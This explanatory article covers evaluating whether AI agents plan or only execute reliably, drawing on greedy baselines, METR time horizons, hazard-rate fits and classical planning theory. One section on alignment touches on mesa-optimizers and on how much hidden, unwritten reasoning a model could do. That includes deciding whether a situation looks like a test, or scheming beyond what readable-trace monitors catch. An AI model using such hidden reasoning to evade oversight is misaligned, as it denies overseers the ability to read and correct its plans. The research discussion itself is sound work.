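# Telling planning from reliable execution in evaluations of AI agents

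## What planning is, and why a success rate does not reveal it

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act. It can search the web, run code or fill in a form, read the result, and act again until it finishes the job. Researchers and developers compare agents mainly by success rate, the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent completes. Agents now finish longer jobs, but there is more than one way to finish a long job, so a high success rate alone doesn't show that they plan.

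A traveller in Madrid has to be in Lisbon for a meeting at nine on Thursday morning, and has €250 for a flight, an airport transfer and one night in a hotel. One flight costs €90 and lands at six on Wednesday evening. Another costs €130 and lands at three that afternoon. The train into town costs €5 and the hotel €110. A comparing agent prices both itineraries in full before it buys anything, then takes the €90 flight. A greedy agent buys the cheapest flight that arrives in time, then the cheapest transfer, then the hotel. Both agents succeed and spend €205.

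Now suppose the €90 flight lands after the last train, so the only way into town is an €80 taxi. The greedy agent buys the same non-refundable ticket and goes €30 over budget. The comparing agent takes the €130 flight and spends €245.

A benchmark might contain 95 easy trips and five with a late flight. A greedy agent that makes no execution errors scores 95%. A comparing agent that avoids every late flight but mistypes the date on one booking in twenty also scores 95% on average. The two agents get the same score even though the first is weak at planning and the second at execution.

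### The basic terms

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also use flight booking as their example. They define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, execution as carrying them out, and knowledge as information about the types of step and how to combine them. Knowledge includes knowing that an airport transfer has a price and where to look it up, while execution includes entering the right date.

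Their definition of planning is slightly too broad for an evaluator. It includes an agent that always books flight, transfer and hotel in that order because most itineraries in its training data do, since that agent has also settled on steps and a sequence. In the narrower sense, planning is choosing which steps to take, and in what order, by considering their later consequences.

A greedy policy ignores the later consequences of its actions. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it as a rule that takes, in each state, the action with the highest immediate score. They prove that whenever such a score ranks one action above another, there is some environment in which the preferred action leads to zero reward and a different choice leads to an arbitrarily large reward. They also prove that in some environments every greedy policy earns nothing, while looking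 one step ahead earns the maximum reward. These worst-case theorems show that such traps can exist, but how many a given benchmark contains has to be measured.

In a task with traps, an early mistake can ruin the whole attempt. Wang and colleagues also ran question-answering tasks in which an agent moves step by step through a graph of linked facts. Greedy and lookahead strategies did equally well when they forced a correct first move, but every strategy failed when they forced a bad one.

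Lookahead depth is how many steps ahead an agent must consider to choose the right action. Task length is the number of steps needed to finish. Both versions of the Lisbon trip are three steps long, but the easy version has a lookahead depth of zero and the late-flight version has a depth of one, because the agent must consider the transfer when choosing the ticket. Booking forty easy trips takes 120 steps and still requires no lookahead. The usual label "long-horizon" refers to length. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it requires.

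Two language models have reached the same result in different ways on a test that asks them to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, represents candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" internally before it starts the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) later gave the same test to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, which also wrote a line ending in "habit". They found nothing inside Gemma that both represented the rhyme and shaped the words leading up to it. Gemma's internal features for "habit" began to affect its output only at the last word.

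Anyone grading the rhymes would pass both models. The finding about Gemma is less secure than the other, however, because the method detects only features that one analysis tool can isolate, so it would miss a plan stored in some other form.

### Three claims an evaluator may want to test

In the late-flight trip, the comparison between the two itineraries can happen in several places. It can happen in the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, retries, checks, keeps memory and determines when to stop. A travel company could write a scaffold that prices every itinerary and gives the model the cheapest one. The comparison can also happen in the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. A trace might list both flights with their total costs. Or the model might compare the itineraries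 in its activations and write down only the name of the flight.

So "the agent plans" can mean that the whole system plans, that the model plans when it can write, or that the model plans in its weights. Agent scores are ambiguous in a similar way, as Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*. If two models score 62 and 58 inside the same scaffold, the difference is evidence about the models under that scaffold, but if each model has a scaffold built to suit it, the difference is between complete products.

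Evidence that the whole system plans is the easiest to get. The evaluator needs tasks that a greedy policy fails, such as the late-flight trip, and a full description of the system that passed them. It doesn't matter which part of the system made the comparison. A firm that wants to buy an AI travel agent may reasonably need no further evidence.

To show that the model plans when it can write, the evaluator also has to remove the plan from the scaffold. Zhu and colleagues observe that scaffolds differ in whether they break a task into parts, prompt the model to reflect on errors, or make it replan, and conclude that a comparison between models has to hold these routines fixed. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't make the models do the planning themselves. If the shared scaffold prices every itinerary, all the models will look like planners.

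The trace must also influence the action. If the model chose a flight before writing its comparison, the comparison did not affect the choice. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examines this possibility by reading models' hidden states before the reasoning begins, and finds it unlikely that they already contain the full course of the later reasoning. That is some reason to think the writing matters in general, but establishing whether a particular trace determined a particular action requires an experiment on that trace.

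The claim about weights, usually called internal planning, needs the strictest evidence. One behavioural approach is to stop the model from writing and set a task whose answer depends on a known number of steps of lookahead. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses star graphs, in which several branches of equal length run out from a central node. The model sees the graph's connections and the node at the end of one branch, and has to name the first node on the path to it from the centre. Every branch looks the same from the centre, so a model that can't trace the connections does no better than guessing. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to solve graphs needing up to five steps of lookahead. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, reached seven.

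The other approach is to examine the model's internals. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes planning-compatible representations from causally active planning sites. A researcher can detect the former by probing, which means training a small classifier to read information about a future word from the model's activations, but the model may not use that information. Finding a causally active site requires patching, which means replacing the activations at some point and observing whether the later output changes. The suppression of "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku was also a causal test.

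Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, add that a good planner should be branch-aware as well as forward-looking, meaning that it keeps several possible futures available before committing to one. They measured how much statistical information a model's internal states share with the states that produce its later output. The models retained information about correct answers they had not used, and how far ahead their states carried information about later output depended on the task. The researchers use their measure to compare conditions, not as a direct measure of how much a model plans. An average over many prompts also can't show that a model planned on any one of them.

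### What else can produce the score

The most basic confound is a task that never required planning. It may be greedy, like the easy Lisbon trip, or decomposable, meaning that an agent can solve its subtasks one after another without undoing earlier ones. Forty easy trips are decomposable, and so is a list of unrelated bugs, each with the faulty line quoted in the report. Tests designed to measure planning can have the same defect. Xu and colleagues chose not to use Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks, because shallow heuristics can score fairly well on it. They also had to discard the shortest of their own star graphs, because the answer is next to the target and a model can copy it.

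A success rate can also mislead when the scaffold supplies the plan or makes the decisions the benchmark is supposed to test. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The agent's task is to extract clean trade records from an unreliable data service. Two frontier models scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, which left the models very little to decide. The scorer added to the problem because it checked the form of the submission but not whether the records were correct. The scaffold's decisions here were about execution, but a scaffold can take over planning decisions in the same way. For both kinds of decision, the condition they propose is that a score is evidence of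 a model's capability only if the scaffold lets the model make the decisions the benchmark is meant to measure.

Less extreme scaffolds also change scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. The model scored 45.9% under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Six leading models under the standard scaffold differed by only 4.9 points. Some of the 9.5-point gain may come from better planning by the combined system, and some from better tools or error handling, but the total scores don't show how much each contributed. Chen and colleagues call the division of credit between model and harness the most consequential open measurement problem in their survey, and found no controlled comparison that resolves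 it.

The last confound affects only the claim about weights. A model that writes can deliberate in text, so its success is weak evidence of what it can compute internally. There is an architectural reason to expect this. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each word or word-fragment it produces. It can carry a result from the late layers back to the early ones only by writing it down and reading it again. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of the longest chain of computation a network can run between one piece of readable text and the next. The paper notes that, if widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits can't solve planning problems in a standard formal model of sequential choice. A network of limited depth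 should therefore struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

Experimental results support this. Xu and colleagues trained models to write out a backward search from the target. After only twenty training updates, the models solved graphs needing twenty steps of lookahead, the most the researchers tried. This result also counts against Wang and colleagues' description of chain-of-thought reasoning as a greedy policy, because a trace can be greedy but can also contain the whole search.

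In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested fourteen models on a wider range of tasks without letting them write out their reasoning. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. The researchers attribute most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

### Why alignment researchers care about the claim about weights

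Much of the interest in whether AI agents plan goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. If training produces a neural network that runs such a search, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. The worry about agents is that when reward arrives only at the end of a long task, training favours any process that completes the task, and that process might be an internal search over plans.

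People sometimes take success on long tasks as evidence of planning. A 2023 essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that a system which reaches difficult targets despite constant surprises very probably contains strong optimization that steers the world toward particular states. The essay uses "wanting" in a behavioural sense, without claiming that the system has anything like human desire. The argument has some force for whole systems, but it is much weaker as an argument about what goes on in a model's weights. One of the essay's examples of a long-horizon task is writing a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. A writer can do that by deciding on an event, making a note of it, and consulting the note while drafting the earlier chapters. An agent with a file of notes can do the same. [A rising time horizon](#) can also come from fewer mistakes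 per step.

 The length of task an agent can finish is therefore poor evidence of a search inside the model.

Direct evidence on whether sparse rewards produce internal search is mixed. Xu and colleagues gave their models credit only for a correct final answer. Models trained solely on graphs needing six, seven or eight steps of lookahead never did better than guessing, although models trained on five-step graphs could then handle up to eight. Saparov and colleagues had earlier trained small transformers on a mix of shallow and deep problems, and these models learned to look at least fifteen steps ahead in a single pass. The models in the star-graph experiments thus seem to have had more trouble discovering the strategy than running it. Agents usually train on both easy and hard tasks, which may help them discover it, but they can usually also write while they train, which reduces their need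 for internal search.

The answer affects oversight because, if long plans have to pass through text, a person or another model can read the text and catch a dangerous plan. Ward and colleagues judge that three minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for complex long-term scheming. They estimate that this figure has doubled about once a year since 2019, with a 95% interval for the doubling time of 167 to 691 days.

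## How long-task success can rise without better planning

An agent that never looks ahead can finish longer tasks if it makes fewer mistakes per step. A rising success rate therefore doesn't show planning unless evaluators rule out this explanation.

### Fewer mistakes per step

Suppose a task takes L steps and the agent gets each step right with probability p. Suppose also that mistakes on different steps are independent and that one mistake ruins the task. The agent gets two steps right with probability p × p, and all L steps right with probability p^L. To find the length at which it succeeds half the time, set p^L equal to 0.5 and take the logarithm of both sides. This gives L × ln(p) = ln(0.5), so

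L₅₀ = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 that length rises to about 693. When mistakes are rare, this 50% length, L₅₀, is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can handle tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. The calculation doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its steps.

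Forty easy trips to Lisbon take 120 bookings. A greedy agent that gets 99% of bookings right completes all forty trips in 30% of attempts. If its reliability rises to 99.9%, it completes all forty in 89% of attempts, although a test of single bookings would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

An agent can also make just as many mistakes but repair more of them. If one step in a hundred goes wrong and the agent repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and L₅₀ is again about 693. A scaffold that retries failed requests has a similar effect. Neither helps with a mistake the agent can't undo, such as buying the wrong non-refundable ticket.

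These assumptions are crude, since real steps differ in difficulty and one mistake often causes another. p can also depend on planning as well as execution, because an agent that picks the wrong step by not looking ahead has made an error too. We therefore can't use the formula to determine whether planning improved, but it shows that agents can get much better at long tasks without better planning.

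### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known figures on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

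METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(t)

P is the agent's probability of success, and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how much success falls each time the task doubles in length. At P = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, ran METR's code and obtained α = 4.13 and β = 0.70 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, which gives a horizon of about an hour.

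METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. METR leaves out work that splits trivially into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But this rule doesn't exclude tasks that an agent can solve by taking whichever step looks best at the time. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent needs to remember what it has tried, but it might still succeed by fixing each bug as it appears.

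The estimates have become less certain as agents have improved. In January 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated set of tasks. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports its horizon as at least 16 hours. METR also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those.

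METR published its newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

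The growth rate is more certain than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Capping task length at eight hours has a smaller effect, lowering the 50% horizon by 10 to 15% in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

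The November tests also included the more open-ended task of designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. They did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline on these tasks, up from clearly inadequate a year before. A good evaluation design has to anticipate what will go wrong when someone runs it, so weak planning may be part of the problem. But developers also find it harder to train models on work that no program can grade, and that alone could produce the gap.

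### Why success falls as tasks get longer

Even a precise time horizon would not explain why an agent fails on longer tasks. The closest match to the compounding-error formula is in Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, which proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing, called the hazard rate, for each minute the task would take a person. Success then decays with task length as a radioactive isotope decays with time, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

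On this account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a one-hour horizon, fails at a rate of about 1.2% per minute of human working time, and Opus 4.6, with a 12-hour horizon, fails at about 0.1%. A twelvefold drop in the failure rate would explain a year of progress without any change in how far ahead the models plan.

The account also implies that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

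Gus Hamilton then tested the assumption that the hazard rate is constant. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which allows the rate to change. Success on a task of length t becomes

P = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted in February 2026 that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong, because Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every model. The values cluster around 0.6 for AI models, against about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, where a constant hazard would give 25%. It does worse on short tasks, succeeding on 84% of those a tenth as long instead of 93%.

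Ord also notes that k has hardly changed as models have improved. The models' hazard rates have fallen by a similar proportion at every stage of a task. Nothing in the fit connects k with planning, so the stable k does not show that only reliability has improved.

METR's results record whether an agent passed each task, not when it went wrong, so the falling hazard comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. It doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works through a task. Ord pointed out in his first paper that a mixture of tasks can produce this pattern. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each hour of one kind of task and a 90% chance for another kind, and that a benchmark contains equal numbers of both. On average, it gets through one hour 70% of the time, two hours 53% of the time and three hours 43% of the time. The apparent hazard falls from 30%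 in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, although it is constant within every task. Hamilton's result can therefore be consistent with the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which the error rate per step rose as the task went on.

Hilton's alternative drops the idea of accumulating slips. A longer task has more subtasks, and so a better chance of containing a very hard one, and he supposes that the hardest subtask decides the outcome. In his simplified version, the task draws n_T random numbers, the model draws n_M from the same distribution, and the model succeeds if it has drawn the largest number overall. Each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so

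P = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians use to rate chess players, with task duration in place of the opponent's rating. If n_T is proportional to human time, the formula has the same shape as METR's curve, and its slope should be 1 when time is on a natural-log scale. Hilton's fitted slopes for AI models ran from 0.71 to 1.13, and he argues that noisy measurements of human time would push them below 1. The formula also implies that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is almost exactly the ratio METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is weak support, however, because METR's 15-minute estimate of the 80% horizon comes from a curve of the same shape.

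Hilton grants that his account ignores failures on easier subtasks, just as Ord's ignores recovery from small errors. In reply, Ord suggests treating a task as a series of challenges of varying difficulty and multiplying the probabilities of passing each one. This model reduces to a constant hazard if all the challenges are equally hard, and comes close to Hilton's account if one is far harder than the rest.

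### Why a good fit does not identify the cause

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead. But Ord reports that the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is twenty times shorter on the Weibull curve than on the logistic. METR doesn't publish these 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

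Repeated runs of the same task provide evidence that the curves leave out. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, which was then about two and a quarter hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result on all six runs. So random slips can't explain all the failures. The agent consistently lacks something that certain tasks require, which could be planning. A greedy agent always passes the easy Lisbon trip and always fails the late-flight trip. But an agent that doesn't know how to use a particular software library would produce the same pattern.

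Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks, letting difficulty rise with human time at whatever rate best fitted the data. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, by contrast, an agent that completes 95% of two-minute tasks should complete only 46% of 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

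Better planning could even produce METR's curve by itself. This would happen if the lookahead depth a task requires went up by one each time its length doubled, and the log-odds of success fell by a fixed amount with each extra step. Substituting log₂(t) for depth then gives exactly the equation that METR fits, and an agent that could look one step further ahead would double its time horizon. There is no particular reason to believe that depth grows this way, but the data can't rule it out. The dataset that Nguyen and Fithian used records the AI, the task, the human time and the outcome of each run, but it has no measure of lookahead. If longer tasks tend to need more lookahead, a curve of success against time will combine the effects of task length and lookahead.

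### Varying length and lookahead separately

An evaluator can separate the two effects by changing length while keeping lookahead fixed, and then changing lookahead while keeping length fixed. The Lisbon trips show what to expect. Suppose the agent has every price from the start, so that comparing itineraries requires no extra searches, and each trip takes three bookings. If mistakes are independent, the success rates are:

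| Agent | One easy trip (3 steps, depth 0) | Forty easy trips (120 steps, depth 0) | One late-flight trip (3 steps, depth 1) | Forty trips, one with a late flight (120 steps, depth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 99% reliable per step | 97% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy, 99.9% reliable per step | 99.7% | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| Comparing, 99% reliable per step | 97% | 30% | 97% | 30% |

Greater reliability nearly triples the greedy agent's success rate on forty easy trips but doesn't improve its success on the late-flight trip. Looking ahead raises success on the late-flight trip from 0% to 97% but makes no difference on the easy trips. Real agents will fall between these extremes, and an evaluator can estimate a separate planning term only if task length and required lookahead vary independently in the data.

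To change length alone, an evaluator must add steps of the same kind as the existing ones. Otherwise the longer task may contain a harder subtask, as in Hilton's account, or require knowledge that the shorter one didn't. To change lookahead alone, the evaluator can keep the three bookings and make the cheap flight cause a problem at a later one. In one version, the flight's late arrival makes the transfer expensive. In another, the transfer still costs €5, but the affordable hotel's reception has closed by the time the traveller arrives, so the agent must think two bookings ahead when it chooses the flight. If success falls from the first version to the second while the easy trip stays at 97%, the number of steps can't be the cause.

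## Checking whether a task can be solved greedily or in independent pieces

An evaluator who writes tasks like the Lisbon trips knows how much lookahead each one needs. Most benchmarks don't include this information, so evaluators have to find it out before treating a score as evidence of planning. The easiest way is to run simple programs that can't plan, or can look only one step ahead, and see which tasks they pass.

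### Running the baselines

The first baseline should be an agent that does nothing. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, grades mainly by whether the database ends up in the right state. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund, and the agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. An agent that quits immediately also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks. Zhang and colleagues, who audited ComtradeBench, put the retail figure at five of 115 tasks.

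The next baseline is an agent that acts at random. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through interactive behavioural experiments, ran each task ten times with a script that pressed a random valid key on every trial. After an early run, it tightened two measures, dropped a third and replaced a fourth because random key presses had passed them too easily. The random agent still averaged 31 on the final composite score, so an agent that scores 35 has done little better than chance. Tasks that these two baselines pass are not evidence of planning or execution, and the evaluator should drop them or fix the scoring.

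A rule-based baseline is a fixed program for one type of task, such as the script that nearly matched two frontier models on ComtradeBench. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had language models write such programs in Python for ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. A domain is a family of tasks with the same rules, such as delivering packages by truck. Each program takes the current state and returns one action. For each domain, the researchers kept the program that did best on ten small problems and ran it unchanged on 90 problems, many of them far larger. The program solved all 90 in six domains and none in two others.

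When a fixed rule passes every task in a family, an agent can pass them too without planning any of them individually. It may have planned anyway, but its score isn't evidence that it did. The evaluator should read the rule's program before concluding this, since code that picks a single action can contain a search. The evaluator should also check the length of the solutions. Some of the programs' delivery plans were about 100 times longer than those of LAMA, a standard planning program, partly because the rule sometimes took random actions that undid earlier ones. Such a rule might fail under a limit on steps or cost.

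The last two baselines need a scoring rule and a way to save and restore the environment. The greedy baseline tries each available action, scores the result and takes the best. One-step lookahead also tries every action that could follow each one, then takes the first action of the best pair. It passes the late-flight trip, which the greedy baseline fails, but both fail the version in which the hotel's reception has closed.

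Evaluators should record results separately for each task. In the benchmark of 95 easy trips and five late flights, the two baselines' results differ only on the late flights, so only those five tasks can provide evidence of lookahead. A task that both baselines fail may need deeper lookahead or knowledge missing from the scoring rule, such as the hotel's opening hours. A deeper search with the same scoring rule can help distinguish these cases.

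### Looking for irreversible mistakes

An agent that can undo its mistakes doesn't need to foresee them, because it can notice a bad action and go back. So the next step is to take the runs in which the greedy baseline failed, restore the state after each action, and have a solver check whether success was still possible. The trap is the first action that made success impossible. The solver has to search exhaustively, which is practical only for fairly small tasks.

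Classical planning, the branch of AI that studies tasks with known rules and fully visible states, has a more general version of this check. Its search programs often use a heuristic, an estimate of the distance to the goal. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2005) studied an idealised heuristic called h⁺, the number of actions needed if no action ever made anything false. A truck that drives from Paris to London would then count as being in both cities.

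In the Lisbon trip, h⁺ is calculated as if spending didn't reduce the traveller's money. After buying the late flight, the traveller has €160 left and needs €190 for the taxi and hotel, but h⁺ still puts the goal two purchases away. Hoffmann calls a state like this an unrecognised dead end, meaning that the goal can't be reached but the heuristic gives a finite distance to it. If h⁺ is infinite, the dead end is recognised, and a search program can avoid it.

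Of the 30 benchmark domains that Hoffmann analysed, 24 have no unrecognised dead ends, and in 20 of those no action can put the goal out of reach. The other six domains have unrecognised dead ends and are the most like the late-flight trip. They include Mystery, where trucks burn fuel that can't be replaced.

A search can also get stuck without reaching a dead end. It may be in a local minimum, where every way forward first makes the heuristic worse, or on a bench, where the heuristic stays the same for a while. Hoffmann measured the exit distance, the number of steps from such a state to one where a single further action improves on the original value. In 17 of the 24 domains, the exit distance from local minima has a fixed upper limit regardless of task size, and 13 of those 17 have no local minima at all. In 12 of the 17, the exit distance from benches also has a fixed limit.

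Those 12 domains are easy for enforced hill-climbing, which searches outward from the current state until it finds a better one, moves there and starts again. The time each search takes grows exponentially with its depth, but if the depth has a fixed limit, the total time is only polynomial in the size of the task. Logistics, which involves moving packages by truck and plane, has no local minima, and the exit distance from its benches is at most one, so an improvement is never more than two steps away, even if the whole delivery takes hundreds of steps.

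Exit distance is close to a measure of lookahead depth, but computing h⁺ exactly is intractable, so real planners approximate it. Even a fixed limit on exit distance can be large, such as the 31 steps Hoffmann's proof gives for one domain. These are also worst-case results about whole domains. Hoffmann notes that the competition problems in Airport, Assembly and Rovers included few of the hardest cases those domains allow. A benchmark can belong to a difficult domain but contain only easy tasks, so evaluators have to run the baselines on the actual tasks.

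### Why "greedy" depends on the scoring rule

Whether a greedy agent can solve a task depends on the heuristic it follows, as Blocksworld shows. In Blocksworld, an agent rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time, and only the top block of a stack can move. In one of Hoffmann's examples, block B sits on block A, and a robot arm is holding block C. The goal is to have B on the table and C on B. The arm should put C on the table first, but this raises h⁺ from three to four. Placing C straight onto B keeps h⁺ at three, because h⁺ ignores that C would then be in the way. An agent that follows h⁺ therefore puts C on B, and its only possible next move is to pick C up again.

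By this measure, the lookahead that Blocksworld requires grows without limit as stacks get taller. If a stack of n blocks has to move onto another block in the same order, the arm must take the whole stack apart before h⁺ improves. But in a version without the arm, where each move takes a block directly from one place to another, h⁺ has no local minima.

An agent can also solve every Blocksworld problem without search by putting every block on the table, then building the required stacks from the bottom up. No block has to move more than twice. A greedy agent can follow a score based on the same idea. A block counts as settled if it and everything beneath it are in their final positions. The score gives two points for each settled block and one point for any other block on the table.

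Suppose that C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a stack with A on B and B on C. The starting score is two, for A and B. Moving C to the table puts it in its final position and raises the score to four. Putting B on C raises it to five, and putting A on B completes the stack and raises it to six. The greedy agent never has to accept a lower score or undo a move, and the same is true with 400 blocks as long as the goal gives every block a place.

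The results from Chen, Zenn and colleagues show the same contrast. A standard search guided by an approximation of h⁺ solved 28 of the 90 Blocksworld problems within 30 minutes each, while the fixed program solved all 90. If an evaluator had tried only the search, Blocksworld would have looked like a demanding test of planning.

A greedy baseline's failure shows only that the task isn't greedy under the scoring rule used. Its success can also be misleading. If the score were the true distance to the goal, a greedy agent could solve any solvable task, because the score would already contain all the lookahead. Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2021) make this point about their own method in *Expressing and Exploiting the Common Subgoal Structure of Classical Planning Domains*, and restrict it to quantities that a program can compute efficiently. It is sensible to try several scoring rules that are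 quick to compute, including any that an expert in the task would suggest, and to call a task non-greedy only if they all fail.

Whether a task can be solved greedily can also depend on what counts as success. Finding a *shortest* Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large problem. The unstacking rule doesn't solve this problem because it often moves blocks that could have stayed put. A Blocksworld benchmark that requires the shortest plan therefore measures quite different abilities from one that accepts any valid plan.

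### Looking for subgoals that can be met one at a time

Even a task with no obvious greedy solution may split into pieces that are each easy, but solving them one at a time can force the agent to undo its work. In the stacking problem above, an agent that starts by getting A onto B has to take A off again to put B on C. If it instead starts by putting B on C while C is still on A, it has to unstack both blocks to reach A. If it first moves C to the table, it can put B on C and then A on B without undoing anything.

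*General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) gives a formal measure of this, called width. It is based on a search that tries shorter action sequences first and discards any state that doesn't make some combination of up to k facts true for the first time. With k = 1, the search keeps a state only if it contains a fact that no earlier state contained. A task's width is the smallest k for which there is a set of fact combinations, each with at most k facts, that meets two conditions. At least one combination must be true at the start, and every shortest action sequence that reaches a combination in the set must either solve the task optimally or become a shortest sequence to another combination in the set when one action is added. If a task has width k and involves N facts, the search finds a shortest solution after expanding at most N^k states.

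In Blocksworld, clearing a given block has width 1, and putting one given block on another has width 2. The width of Blocksworld as a whole has no upper limit, assuming NP-hard problems can't be solved efficiently. If it had a limit, this search would efficiently find shortest plans, which is an NP-hard problem.

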